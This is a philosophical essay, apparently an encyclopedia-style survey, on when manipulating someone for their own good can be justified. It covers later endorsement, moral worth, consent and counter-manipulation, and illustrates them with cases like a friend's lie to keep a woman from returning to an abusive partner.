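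Several philosophers have tried to say when approval of this kind is genuine. Wilkinson suggests that it might be genuine when the person is responding to reasons, a condition George Sher uses. Wilkinson also notes that on Wayne Sumner's view, people can genuinely endorse their lives even after indoctrination. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects that Dworkin accepts later endorsement but then puts arbitrary limits on it. Sher's condition seems less arbitrary, since one can ask whether the student would change his mind if he saw good evidence that the class had been useless.

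The same article objects that Dworkin pays too much attention to profound convictions, when many of people's convictions are fairly unreflective. This matters for manipulation too. Most people have never thought about why they value their friends. If only carefully considered approval counted, their friends would hardly be doing them any good, even if nobody had tricked them into valuing those friends.

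#### Wilkinson's objections

Wilkinson rejects the constraint altogether. He objects, among other things, that for certain important kinds of mistake it is either impossible to believe or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wants. To illustrate how this might work, suppose the recluse avoids people because he is wrongly convinced that everyone who meets him dislikes him. It seems incredible that friendship can do nothing for him until he corrects this mistake. So perhaps the constraint should apply only to people who get the facts right and still think friendship worthless. But then it protects very few people from the neighbour, because most people who turn down something good are wrong about some fact.

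Wilkinson also argues that the constraint can't deal sensibly with people who change their minds. He mentions Derek Parfit's example of poets who become worse judges of their own work as they age. Suppose a poet is proud of her early poems at thirty but dismisses them at seventy, when her taste has gone. It would be strange if the poems then no longer counted as having made her life better. But if her earlier opinion counts and the later one doesn't, Dworkin has to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that she was right at thirty. In that case, the poems seem to have made her life better mostly because they were good, rather than because she thought they were.

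Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson answers that other people can't directly compromise someone's integrity, at least as philosophers usually understand it. Suppose a host falsely tells a vegetarian that the soup contains no meat, and she eats it. She has a serious complaint, but it isn't that she failed to live with integrity, because she hasn't betrayed her principles.

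Integrity can even count in favour of manipulation. Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion, against his convictions. Dworkin thinks the man has a right to it, though Wilkinson points out that the man is choosing against his critical interests. A fellow believer who tricked him into refusing would be helping him to die in keeping with his convictions. Most people would be appalled, and telling them that the trick was good for his integrity would be an odd way to reassure them.

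### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Even if the target of manipulation receives the benefit, something may be missing from what they did to get it. In his 2018 work on manipulation and paternalism, Gorin develops this idea from recent writing on moral worth. Kant's example of a right action without moral worth is a shopkeeper who gives honest change because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper deserves no particular credit for it. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold, roughly, that a right action has moral worth when the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

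Gorin extends this beyond morality. A sensible action can also have or lack worth, depending on whether the person does it for the reasons that make it sensible. Tonya and the student each did something sensible because of a lie, so neither deserves the credit that acting on the real reasons would have earned them. Gorin uses this lack of worth to explain why manipulating people for their own good is wrong, when it is.

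This differs from Enoch's complaint about the nudge in the kosher cafeteria, which was that the man's own say over his lunch didn't fully explain why he lived up to his commitments. Someone can have the final say and still act for a poor reason. If the student had come up with the idea of his gift himself, no one would have interfered with his autonomy, but his enrolment would have had no more worth.

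That example also shows a limit of the argument. An action can lack worth without its result losing any value. If a man sees his doctor to get out of a meeting and she finds a tumour, his motive doesn't make the discovery any less valuable to him. Irving did take away Tonya's chance to stay for her own reasons, and that chance is worth more if an honest conversation might have worked. But he didn't take away any credit she was about to earn, since without him she would probably have gone back.

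The argument also has trouble with manipulation that uses only good reasons, which Gorin thinks is possible. If the policies his global-warming candidate argued for were right, many of her voters supported them for the reasons that made them right, and their votes seem to have had full worth. If she still manipulated these voters, the manipulation can't have been wrong because their votes lacked worth.

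### Goods that depend on how a person gets them

Manne's argument sounds right about love but wrong about morphine, which suggests that the answer depends on the good. Some goods consist partly in the person's own thinking, feeling or effort, and manipulation can replace what makes them valuable. Other goods are much the same however the person gets them.

The value of health, money and safety depends very little on how people get them. If someone tricks a friend into seeing a doctor, who removes a tumour in time, the friend is as healthy as if he had gone for a good reason. An employee who was enrolled in a pension plan because he never read the letter about it can spend the money at seventy just as well as someone who saved deliberately, though he may take less satisfaction in it.

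Understanding is different because manipulation can't produce it directly. A teacher can flatter a student into believing that a theorem is true, but the student won't understand it until he can follow the proof. A teacher who tricks him into studying the proof may leave his understanding undamaged, but if the trick replaces the lesson, the student gains at most a true belief.

Achievement works in a similar way. Suppose a coach tells a tired runner that she is ten seconds behind her best time when she is level with it, and she speeds up and breaks her record. He deceived her, but the record is still her achievement because she ran the race. If he had secretly shortened the course, she would have had the medal and the applause without the achievement.

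With friendship and love, it matters what the deception was about. The friends in *Much Ado About Nothing* let Beatrice and Benedick each overhear that the other is secretly in love with them. This is a lie when they tell it, but the two already enjoy each other's company more than they admit, and the qualities they come to love are real. If the friends had instead convinced Beatrice that a dull man was witty by writing his letters for him, she would have fallen in love with somebody who didn't exist. It also matters who did the deceiving. If a neighbour lures a recluse to a party by inventing a broken tap, the recluse could become good friends with another guest, but he will find it harder to be friends with the neighbour.

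Faith probably depends on its source at least as much. If a preacher stages a miracle and a man believes because of it, his faith rests on a fraud, even if God exists and approves of his prayers. But someone pressured into joining a church can later find a better reason to stay, and then his belief no longer rests on the pressure. Wilkinson calls the relation between coercion and belief complicated and refers readers to a biography of Augustine. Augustine came to support using the law against a rival church partly because people the law had driven into his own congregations seemed to him to have become sincere members.

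Whether one of these goods survives manipulation depends largely on what the manipulation did. The good can be nearly complete if the manipulation put the person in a position to think, love or make an effort for herself, but she has at best an imitation of it if the manipulation replaced her own thought, love or effort.

#### A first concert

Suppose a man thinks classical music is for snobs and has turned down every invitation to hear any. His sister falsely tells him that an old school friend will be at a concert and is longing to see him. The man goes, looks for his friend in the interval and is cross not to find him. But a slow movement by Schubert in the second half stays with him. He borrows a recording, then others. Ten years later he goes to concerts most weeks, and can explain what he hears in them and why one performance is better than another.

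His love of music is a good that depends heavily on how he came by it, since it consists in listening and understanding. But the lie seems to have taken little from it, because the lie only got him to the first concert, and he went back for the music. He would pass Dworkin's test, just as the child who had to practise the piano would, because nothing his sister did made him a worse judge of Schubert. On Gorin's view, only his going to the first concert lacked worth. Even Manne can agree that music is good for him now, though she would say that his sister gave him a new interest rather than serving one he already had.

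We can check this by supposing he learns the truth. He may be angry with his sister, and he loses the story he liked to tell about discovering music by luck. But he still wants to use his ticket for Thursday.

Now suppose his sister had kept going, telling him after every concert that he had a remarkable ear and getting her friends to say so too. He attends just as often, but he listens mainly for things to say afterwards. He gets pleasant evenings and insincere praise, but not the good that his sister could point to in the first version. If he learned the truth, he would feel foolish, stop going, and lose what he has.

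Most real cases fall between the two. The first man may have stuck with music in the early months partly because he enjoyed surprising people, and only gradually come to hear more in it. What his sister did for him then becomes more valuable as his reasons improve. Whether his later approval justifies the lie is a separate question, because something can be good for him even if she had no right to bring it about that way.

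### How much is left to weigh

A benevolent manipulator can therefore usually claim to have done some good, but how much depends on the kind of good. Irving can claim nearly all the value of Tonya's safety. The fundraiser can claim the full value of the children's meals, because it doesn't depend on the donor's state of mind, though he can't claim to have made her more generous. The teacher can claim the value of what the student learned, since the student did the learning himself. The matchmaker can claim the value of the marriage if the couple came to love each other as they really are, but very little of it if she had to invent their virtues.

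A manipulator deciding what to do should give still less weight to understanding, friendship and the other goods that depend on the person's own activity, because manipulation can't guarantee them. The sister couldn't know that her brother would love Schubert. Her lie could only get him to one concert, which he might well have hated, and the rest was up to him. A friend who tricks someone into having a tumour removed is in a much stronger position, because the operation will work just as well if the patient never agrees to it.

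## When a good end outweighs, cancels or leaves untouched the wrong

Irving can claim nearly the full value of Tonya's safety, but he may still have been wrong to lie to her. That depends partly on whether manipulation is absolutely, *pro tanto* or only *prima facie* wrong.

### From always wrong to not even typically bad

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these positions using the case of a captured bomber who won't reveal where his bomb is. The interrogator falsely tells him that his accomplices have run off with his money, and the bomber gives up the location out of spite.

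On the absolute view, the interrogator should have let the bomb explode rather than trick the bomber. A defender could say that the bomber, not the interrogator, would have been responsible for the deaths. That might explain why she is allowed to refuse to trick him, but the absolute view requires her to refuse. It also forbids Irving to lie to Tonya, no matter how likely her partner is to kill her.

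If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, the lives saved can outweigh the wrong of tricking the bomber. Factors other than consequences, such as his bad character or evil intentions, might count too. Tonya has no evil intentions, so Irving has less to appeal to than the interrogator. If the bomber would have talked when asked, the interrogator should have asked him instead of tricking him.

If manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, the presumption against it may fail in the bomber's case, and then the interrogator has no moral reason to ask him first. This isn't absurd, since few people would think she wronged the bomber by tricking him, even if he would have told anyone who brought him a coffee. The same claim about Tonya is much harder to believe, because she has a grievance against Irving if he lied to her when a reminder of why she left would have kept her at home.

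The difference may be that the bomber brought the trick on himself. In a 2023 article, Sophie Gibert describes a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. She thinks the negotiator owes him no apology, which suggests that the manipulation wasn't wrong in any respect. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is normally a gross violation of their rights. So the lack of a duty to apologize may show only that he has lost his right to complain, which Tonya has not. Cases about bombers and hostage takers are good evidence against the absolute view, but we can learn little from them about manipulating an innocent person for her own good.

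Marcia Baron combines the *prima facie* and *pro tanto* views. She thinks there is always a presumption against manipulation, but this presumption fails in some situations, perhaps including sport and drama. Where it holds, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, but strong enough reasons can outweigh the wrong, such as when there is no less wrongful way to prevent some great harm.

On a view like Baron's, a good end will usually outweigh the wrong rather than cancel it. A footballer's feint isn't wrong at all, but that's because both teams are playing a game in which people try to fool each other, and it would be just as innocent in a match that didn't matter. A possible exception is the severely depressed patient in Gorin's example. Gorin doesn't think her doctor's framing was even *pro tanto* wrong, but his reasons include her illness as well as the good the framing did her.

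Shlomo Cohen rejects the presumption against manipulation. In his 2025 book he says that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and he counts many ordinary acts as manipulation. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), he describes a woman who sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast to get herself out of bed, tells her small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is a grown-up, gives a colleague a slightly exaggerated reason for being late, and beams at her grouchy landlord.

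Cohen (2026), in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, defends the view in two steps. He first argues that manipulation isn't *pro tanto* wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. But every case could still have some wrong-making feature even if no single feature appears in all of them, just as every bad meal has something wrong with it, although some are burnt and others are cold. To close this gap, Cohen needs cases of manipulation that have no wrong-making feature. The smile at the landlord may be one, but many people would say that because the smile is innocent, it isn't manipulation at all.

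Cohen then argues that manipulation isn't bad even in one respect, because people can't do without it. It helps them cooperate, calms their fears and gets them to understand each other when argument would make things worse. But something indispensable can still be bad in one respect. Surgery saves lives, yet we would prefer to get the same results without cutting anyone open. Cohen could answer that few people would want a life without charm or tact. That seems right about the smile and the race to get dressed. Irving's lie is more like surgery, since he tried honest reasons first and presumably would have been glad if they had worked.

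On Cohen's view, the parent doesn't need a good end to justify her trick with the pyjamas, but Irving needs one because he deceived his friend. So Baron and Cohen could agree about what Irving did but disagree about whether being manipulation made it wrong.

### Excusing the manipulator

A good motive can also make someone less blameworthy without making what he did right. Suppose a man misreads a letter from his mother's doctor and concludes that she will die if she keeps living alone. He tells her, falsely, that her landlord is selling the house, and she moves in with him. She was in no danger and preferred her own home. We would blame him less than a son who told the same lie to get her pension, but his love for her doesn't outweigh the wrong, since the lie did her no good. He has an excuse, though only a partial one if he could have rung the doctor.

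Excuses can also apply when the danger is real. If Tonya already has her coat on and Irving panics, he may blurt out the false story about her friends when one honest sentence would have stopped her. Her safety doesn't justify the lie, because it was unnecessary, but she could easily forgive him.

Manipulation can also be *pro tanto* wrong without being blameworthy. Noggle set out in 1996 to show why all forms of manipulative action are morally blameworthy, which is a stronger claim than that they are all *pro tanto* wrong. The interrogator may have done something *pro tanto* wrong, but it would be strange to blame her if she had no other way to save the city.

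Cholbi observes in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) that paternalism is in an important sense always well intentioned, since it aims to make people better off. If good intentions were enough to justify it, no paternalist could act wrongly. A manipulator's good intentions are a reason to be gentle with him, but his defenders still have to show that he was right.

### What the good end has to outweigh

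How much a good end matters also depends on why manipulation is wrong. If it were wrong only because it harms the target, all successful paternalistic manipulation would be innocent, which few people believe. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein 2025) gives two grounds for calling manipulation wrong. The Kantian ground is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The other is a less direct concern with welfare, that manipulators displace the choices of people who probably know more about their own lives than an outsider does.

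This is a good reason to distrust people who think they are manipulating someone for that person's own good, because many of them will be mistaken about what is good. It applies less to a manipulator who does know better. Tonya knows more about her own life than Irving does, but tonight he may be the better judge of whether her partner will hit her again. If he is right about that, she has little to complain about under the argument from welfare.

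#### Using someone's agency

Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills says they are interested in reasons as "causal levers", and Thomas Hill finds in Kant the idea that respecting people involves reasoning with them instead. Taken too strictly, this explanation would rule out every appeal to feeling, including many that nobody minds. Massimo Renzo's 2025 account avoids that problem. He thinks a manipulator uses the target's own ability to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. The interrogator's trick, for example, works only because the bomber can draw conclusions from what she tells him.

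This explanation seems not to apply to Irving, whose end is the one Tonya had already chosen. Renzo replies that a person who manipulates someone into achieving her own goal makes her happiness his end, but does not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes, the end being that you achieve your goal.

The goal is the same whether it is Tonya's or Irving's, but the difference would show if Tonya changed her mind. Suppose her partner gets treatment, and a year later she decides after long thought to give him another chance, so staying away is no longer her goal. If Irving keeps repeating the story about her friends, staying away was his goal all along. If he drops the story because the decision is hers, he imposed much less on her, though he still chose for her how she would reach her goal that night.

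Renzo's reply depends heavily on the word "imposing". An honest friend may want Tonya to stay away just as badly, but he imposes nothing on her if he gives her his reasons and lets her weigh them. So the objection must be to how Irving pursued his end. On this view, a good end can outweigh the wrong but leaves it untouched.

#### The terms of a relationship

Greenspan agrees that a good end doesn't answer the target's complaint, but she thinks the complaint is about fairness. A manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over someone else's choice, which she compares to price-fixing. She says that imposing an agenda on someone can be unfair even if the agenda is wiser than the target's own or serves the common good. One of her examples is a charity advertisement telling readers that they can help a child or turn the page. If the advertisement singled out one reader, it wouldn't deceive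 her, but it would make it hard for her to refuse.

According to Greenspan, the relationship between the two people can answer the complaint. A teacher may put on uncritical enthusiasm for her subject and keep quiet about problems that would deter a beginner, because motivating students is part of her job. People also expect their friends to cheer them up, which may not work if the friends say that they are doing it. But the teacher who told her student that he had a rare gift did more than her role allows, because she went beyond enthusiasm for the subject and misled him about himself.

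Greenspan applies the same idea to a suspect whom the police question with a "good cop" and a "bad cop". The suspect may have no reasonable complaint if he has shown signs that nothing more straightforward will work on him. Otherwise, he can resent the police for failing to treat him as someone who responds to reasons. Even a suspect therefore has some claim to an honest approach first, except perhaps when there is no time for one.

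Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* discusses a case very close to Tonya's. A woman's abusive ex-boyfriend comes to see her while she is out, and her roommate doesn't tell her, fearing the two will get back together. Tsai thinks a close relationship can cancel some of the reasons against interfering, so that what would be *pro tanto* wrong between strangers may not be objectionable at all between friends. People who share a history and trust each other are less likely to insult each other by stepping in.

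But trust also makes it worse when a friend deceives you. The roommate kept quiet about a visit, while Irving told Tonya something false about the people she would turn to for help. Their friendship may explain why it was his business to stop her, whereas a stranger who tried would have been presumptuous. But the friendship doesn't make the false story easier to justify, and perhaps makes it harder, since she believed the story because it came from him.

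#### Gibert's appeal to other rights

Gibert denies that there is a special wrong of manipulation. In a passage Parmer quotes, she says manipulation is wrong if, only if and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving her more reasons, in a way that infringes one of her other rights against interference. She supports this with cases in which someone worsens another person's reasoning and, she thinks, does nothing wrong. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into taking bad shots.

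On this view, anyone who defends a manipulator should start by asking which right he infringed. Irving presumably infringed Tonya's right not to be misled, and her safety may justify that. An employer who sets a pension default seems to infringe no right, so he doesn't need to justify it by pointing to the employees' comfortable retirement. This result should appeal to people who find the default harmless.

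The view has more trouble with the woman who nagged her husband until he gave up smoking. She didn't mislead him, and it is hard to name a right she infringed. If she infringed none, then on this view her four months of nagging weren't wrong, and wouldn't have been even if he had been in perfect health and she had only disliked the smell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibert has to show that every clearly wrongful case violates some right, and that we have independent reason to believe in that right. Renzo has also criticised her account.

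Parmer presses the second point with an example from Gibert's article. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this *ad hoc*, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights and accepts a right against being misled while denying one against being manipulated. The criticism is fair but not decisive, because most people already believe in a right not to be misled, independently of this example. A right against nagging would look much more like something invented to save the theory.

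Parmer also notes that if Gibert is right, the complaint "you manipulated me" is never quite enough by itself, though people make it all the time. Gibert would need to explain why so many people are mistaken about what they are complaining of.

### Weighing respect against benefit

If manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful or unfair, it is unclear how any benefit could make up for that. Doubling the benefit doesn't make a lie half as disrespectful. Cholbi raises this problem for views that object to paternalism because it interferes with a person's rational will. On these views, a paternalistic act is praiseworthy for its beneficence, but it is still an objectionable interference however much good it does.

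Cholbi thinks that whether a paternalist may interfere depends on both how much the target benefits and how the act engages with the target's will. A threshold of benefit alone would be too simple, on this view, because some interferences are worse than others. Suppose two people want to make a friend more frugal. One insists that she bring no gifts to his birthday. The other disables the pop-up advertisements on her computer that feed her compulsive spending. Cholbi thinks the second interferes more seriously with her will.

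To compare interferences, Cholbi distinguishes three powers. Recognition is seeing an option as worth considering, discrimination is choosing among the recognised options, and satisfaction is carrying out the choice. An interference is worse if it affects a power more central to the person's identity, or if it shows more distrust of her competence. The LSE blog post *Identity Threat* gives the example of Tina, who wants to keep Ursula from going to a college called Middling. Tina could make it harder for Ursula to enrol, make Middling look less attractive, or keep Ursula from taking Middling seriously at all. Ursula has more reason to resent the second plan than the first, and most reason to resent the third.

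This ranking gives Irving a reason to take Tonya's car keys rather than lie to her, because taking the keys interferes with her carrying out a decision, while lying interferes with her making one. Raz's comparison between manipulation and coercion did not give him that reason.

Cholbi's view also implies that it would be even worse for Irving to fill Tonya's evening with films and old stories so that going back never crosses her mind, because he would then interfere with her recognition of the option. This is harder to accept, since most people would think the distraction kinder than the lie. Cholbi can reply that lying is a separate wrong from paternalism. He warns that most paternalistic acts also belong to some other kind, such as deception or coercion, which can distort our reactions to them. Perhaps the lie is worse overall because Irving adds deception to the interference. But then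 the distinction between the three powers helps less in judging manipulation than it seemed to, because manipulators so often use methods that are objectionable for other reasons.

Cholbi's account also gives no measure of how much benefit outweighs a given amount of disrespect, but it still allows some comparisons. If a benefit would not justify taking Tonya's keys, it would not justify a lie that interferes with her more deeply and does her no more good. And when two methods would work equally well, a benevolent person should choose the less intrusive one. People make similar judgments about promises. Most of us think you may break a lunch appointment to drive a neighbour to hospital but not to watch television, though nobody knows exactly how much benefit to someone's health it takes to outweigh a promise.

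### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose taking a heart drug is worth 10 units to a patient. If the doctor exaggerates the danger of going without it, 60 per cent of her patients take it. If she explains the danger honestly, 45 per cent do.

Exaggerating has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6 per patient, and honesty has an expected benefit of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. Since the doctor could get the 4.5 without doing anything wrong, at most the extra 1.5, not the full 6, counts in favour of misleading people. If the wrong of misleading them weighs 2 on the same scale, she should be honest.

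With a hundred patients, she misleads all of them so that 60 will take the drug instead of the 45 who would take it if told the truth. If those 45 are all among the 60, she misleads 45 people who needed only the truth and 40 who refuse the drug anyway.

She would do better to be honest first and consider exaggerating only to the 55 who still refuse. If the exaggeration then wins over 15 of them, the same 60 people take the drug and she has misled 55 instead of 100. Honesty has already failed with these patients, so she can count the whole expected benefit, which is 15/55 × 10, or about 2.7 per patient, enough to outweigh a wrong of 2. Irving is in this position because he tried reasoning with Tonya before he lied.

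This assumes the doctor is right about the drug. Suppose there is a one in five chance that it would harm a patient as much as she expects it to help. Exaggeration persuades 60 per cent of people either way, so its expected benefit falls to 0.6 × (8 − 2) = 3.6. In an honest conversation, a patient may mention something that shows the drug is wrong for him. Suppose honesty still persuades 45 per cent of the patients the drug would help, but only 10 per cent of those it would harm. Its expected benefit is then 3.6 − 0.2 = 3.4, and the advantage of manipulating shrinks from 1.5 to 0.2.

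The advantage can also disappear because manipulation spoils the good. If the benefit were understanding instead of health, a trick might produce a poorer understanding, worth only 7. The expected benefit would then be 4.2, less than the expected benefit of honesty even before counting the wrong of manipulation.

Nobody can measure the wrong of an exaggeration and the harm of a heart attack on the same scale. But even a rough comparison should weigh manipulation against the best honest option the manipulator has. People who defend benevolent manipulation often compare it with doing nothing instead.

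### When the end is good enough

Tsai reports that discussions of paternalism concentrate on how much the target stands to lose and how impaired her judgment is. High stakes matter, but they aren't enough, because even if she could lose her life, manipulating her adds little when an honest warning would be almost as likely to save her.

Honest alternatives include more than argument. Irving could drive over and sit with Tonya, ring the friend she trusts most, or wait, if waiting is safe. The interrogator has none of these options when the bomb will explode in ten minutes.

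If nothing honest will work, the manipulator should still distort as little as he can. Irving could dwell on a justified fear, such as the fear that her partner will hurt her again. On Noggle's account, this would be manipulation only if he made her more frightened than he thought she should be. The false story about her friends would be worse, since it could cut her off from them.

It also matters whether the target shares the end. Irving imposed less on Tonya, who had already decided to leave, than the neighbour imposed on the recluse, who wanted no company. But the target doesn't always have to share the end. The interrogator may trick the bomber, who wants the bomb to explode, because the bomber is threatening other people. Sharing the end matters most when only the target is in danger.

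The donor falls between these cases. She threatens nobody, she may not have wanted to give, and the benefit goes to strangers. If a child would certainly die without her money, and only an exaggerated appeal would get it, saving the child seems to outweigh an afternoon of excessive guilt. Real fundraisers are rarely in that position, because they can usually ask somebody else or ask her honestly. Their exaggeration adds only the extra money it brings in, not all the good the charity does.

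#### Preventing disaster and promoting excellence

These conditions are easier to meet when preventing a disaster than when trying to make someone's life excellent. If Tonya goes back, she may be badly hurt and may not get another chance to leave. A student who turns down a valuable class can usually take it next year, so his teacher has time to persuade him honestly. People also agree more about disasters than about excellence. Almost everyone thinks a broken jaw is bad for you, while sensible people disagree about whether a life devoted to scholarship is better than one spent running a pub. A manipulator who promotes excellence is therefore more likely to be wrong about the good he is doing.

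The cases also differ in what the manipulator leaves the target to decide. Once Tonya is safe, she still has to decide what to do with her life. The dean made that decision for Beth when he had her brainwashed into becoming a more productive scholar. Beth wasn't in any danger, and her achievements don't come close to justifying what he did.

But a unique chance at excellence can matter more than avoiding a small disaster. Suppose a gifted young pianist has until midnight to apply for a scholarship and has lost her nerve. Her uncle tells her, falsely, that the strongest candidate has withdrawn, and she applies. His lie is easier to defend than one that saves her from a ruined dinner, because it helps her take an opportunity that will not come back, and she can still refuse the scholarship if she wins it. So whether manipulation prevents disaster or promotes excellence is only a rough guide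 to how much someone would lose, how permanent the loss would be, and how much of her life she would still get to decide.

### Countering someone else's manipulation

Manipulating people may also seem easier to justify when someone else is already manipulating them. T. M. Wilkinson discusses this in *Counter-Manipulation and Health Promotion* (2017), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among arguments that nudges can be justified even when they are manipulative.

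Suppose cigarette advertisements have convinced a teenager that smokers are glamorous, and health officials respond with posters that make smokers look pathetic. The tobacco company has already influenced him, so he wouldn't decide freely even if the officials did nothing. The posters may roughly cancel that influence and leave him closer to judging smoking on its merits. On Noggle's account, the officials aren't manipulating him if the posters only remove glamour that smoking never deserved, because they are moving his feelings back toward where they should be. They start to manipulate him when they go further and try to make him despise his uncle for smoking a pipe.

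Greenspan has a similar category, "compensatory" manipulation, which makes up for existing unfairness. Her examples include a subordinate who can get an idea accepted only by letting the boss think it is his own. But the subordinate manipulates the person who has unfair power over her, while the health officials manipulate a teenager who has done nothing to deserve it and whom the company has already manipulated. The company's conduct gives the officials a reason to help him, but it doesn't make manipulating him any fairer. Their posters will also reach people who never saw the advertisements, and the officials can't justify manipulating those people as only restoring a balance.

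The comparison with the best honest method still applies. Officials could show teenagers how the advertisements work and who pays for them. If that removes most of the glamour, misleading posters add little.

The same goes for Irving if Tonya wants to go back because her partner keeps sending her messages threatening to kill himself. Her wish to return then comes partly from her partner's pressure, which weakens the objection that Irving is overriding her own choice. But if Irving knows that the partner sent the same messages to his previous girlfriend, he should try telling Tonya that before he invents anything about her friends.

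## Consent, openness and later approval

Irving would be much less to blame if Tonya had asked him to lie to her. If she hadn't, he might say that she would have agreed, that she was glad afterwards, or that he would happily explain what he did to anyone who asked. These replies appeal to somebody's approval, not to how much good the lie did.

### Asking to be manipulated

Ben has tried to give up smoking nine times. He tells his friend Carla to do whatever works, and to trick him if she has to. A week later she tells him, falsely, that the woman he has started seeing can't stand smokers, and he throws his cigarettes away. If he finds out, he can hardly complain that Carla was willing to trick him.

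Ben may still complain about the trick Carla chose. He couldn't approve it in advance, because knowing about it would have spoiled it, but his consent still has some worth. People in drug trials agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a dummy pill, and audiences at magic shows agree to be fooled without knowing how. But they know roughly what sort of thing will happen and how far it will go. Ben's "whatever works" gives Carla much less guidance. It presumably doesn't cover telling him that a scan has found a shadow on his lung, even if no other trick would work as well. She could have asked him to set limits, such as that she wouldn't lie about his health and would tell him the truth by Christmas.

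Ben also can't consent for other people. The woman he is seeing never agreed to let Carla make her out to be intolerant. Likewise, even if Tonya had told Irving to lie to her, her friends could still object if he described them as people who would drop her.

Agreeing to an end is different from agreeing to a method. Tonya decided to leave her partner, but that didn't give Irving permission to deceive her about it. *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of an oncologist who makes a patient's prognosis sound better than it is. The article counts this as clearly for the patient's benefit only if he had already told her to soften bad news. His wanting to stay cheerful wouldn't be enough.

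Consent normally lasts only as long as the person stands by it. But Ben asked for help because he expected to waver, just as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to untie him because he expected to give one. If Ben calls the arrangement off outside a tobacconist's at midnight, Carla has good reason to think this is the craving he warned her about. If he calls it off on a Sunday morning, saying he has thought it over and would rather smoke, she should stop. They could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing beforehand that he can withdraw only after a night's sleep.

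Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a Christian Scientist whose religion, as Enoch imagines it, forbids blood transfusions. The man is deeply committed to refusing them, but when he faces death he gives in and asks for one. Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it to him. One possible explanation is that what a person says now outweighs what he is committed to, in which case Ben may have his cigarette even at midnight. But Enoch allows that the man's excellent reasons to go on living may explain the verdict instead, and Ben has no such reason to smoke.

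Odysseus's crew could end the arrangement by untying the ropes, but Carla's story about the girlfriend keeps misleading Ben until she corrects it. If he withdraws his permission and she only stops inventing new stories, she is still tricking him with the old one, now without his consent.

### What she would have said

When doctors give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion, they cannot ask her first, and it seems natural to justify the transfusion by saying that she would have agreed. Enoch discusses two objections to this justification. One is that consent can justify an act only if somebody actually gives it. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water here under other conditions. The other is that the imagined consent adds nothing to the justification. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion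 by itself.

In reply to the second objection, Enoch points out that she might have agreed for many reasons. She might have feared death, loved her family, wanted to finish a philosophy paper, or simply obeyed doctors all her life. It may be permissible to treat her whenever she would have agreed, and only then. If so, the fact that she would have agreed justifies the treatment, and the doctor doesn't need to know why she would have.

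Enoch's reply to the first objection depends on why consent matters. He compares two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion if awake, one because he is afraid of needles and the other because she is a Christian Scientist. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the first patient, but that treating the second is at least more troubling. The first may see his fear as a nuisance he would like to overcome, while the second's refusal is central to who she is. Enoch even thinks it would be less bad to hide the transfusion afterwards from the frightened patient than from the Christian Scientist.

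Enoch thinks imagined consent can sometimes answer the concern for non-alienation, or living by one's deep commitments. He thinks it can't answer the concern for sovereignty, because once someone has decided, it makes no difference that she would have decided otherwise under better conditions.

This doesn't help Irving much, since Tonya is awake and it is up to her where she spends the evening. It is also unclear what he should imagine asking her. She would say no if he asked tonight whether he could lie to her about her friends, but she might have said yes on the day she left. He can't easily appeal to what she would say if she were thinking clearly, because then she wouldn't need the lie. Enoch mentions a way around this sort of problem, which is to ask what an ideal adviser would want done for the person as she actually is. A clear-headed adviser might well tell Irving to keep Tonya at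 home tonight, but might want him to do it by taking the car keys rather than by lying about her friends.

Enoch takes another case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague is away, and you want to borrow a book from his office. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. It would be silly to reassure him that he would have said yes, because his complaint is that you didn't ask.

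Anyone who relies on imagined consent should therefore explain why he didn't ask. In the transfusion case, the patient was unconscious. In another of Enoch's cases, someone holds a stranger back from an unsafe bridge because they share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived. Irving had months to ask Tonya what she would want him to do if she was tempted to go back. If he never thought of asking, he was careless, but his guess about her answer may still be right. If he didn't ask because he suspected she would say no, he doesn't believe she would have agreed. *When Is It OK to Tell a Well-Meaning Lie?* (Greenberg, Levine and Lupoli, 2018) advises people considering such a lie to check what the other person needs from them.

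Sometimes even asking people whether they want the truth would do harm. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, discusses police officers who tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although he died in great pain. If the officers ask whether she would like to know how much he suffered, they have more or less told her that he did. Stokke is unsure whether the lie is manipulation, since it doesn't steer any choice of hers, but the same problem arises for lies that do. The officers have to guess what she wants, and some widows would want the truth. But they could be gentle without lying, by telling her that they will answer any question she has whenever she wants to ask it.

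### Being glad afterwards

Suppose Tonya finds out two years later and says she is glad that Irving lied. Her approval carries some moral weight. She can forgive him and give up her complaint, just as you can forgive a neighbour who took your ladder without asking. But Irving didn't have her approval when he lied. He could only predict it, and a prediction about what she will think in two years is at least as unreliable as a guess about what she would have said if asked.

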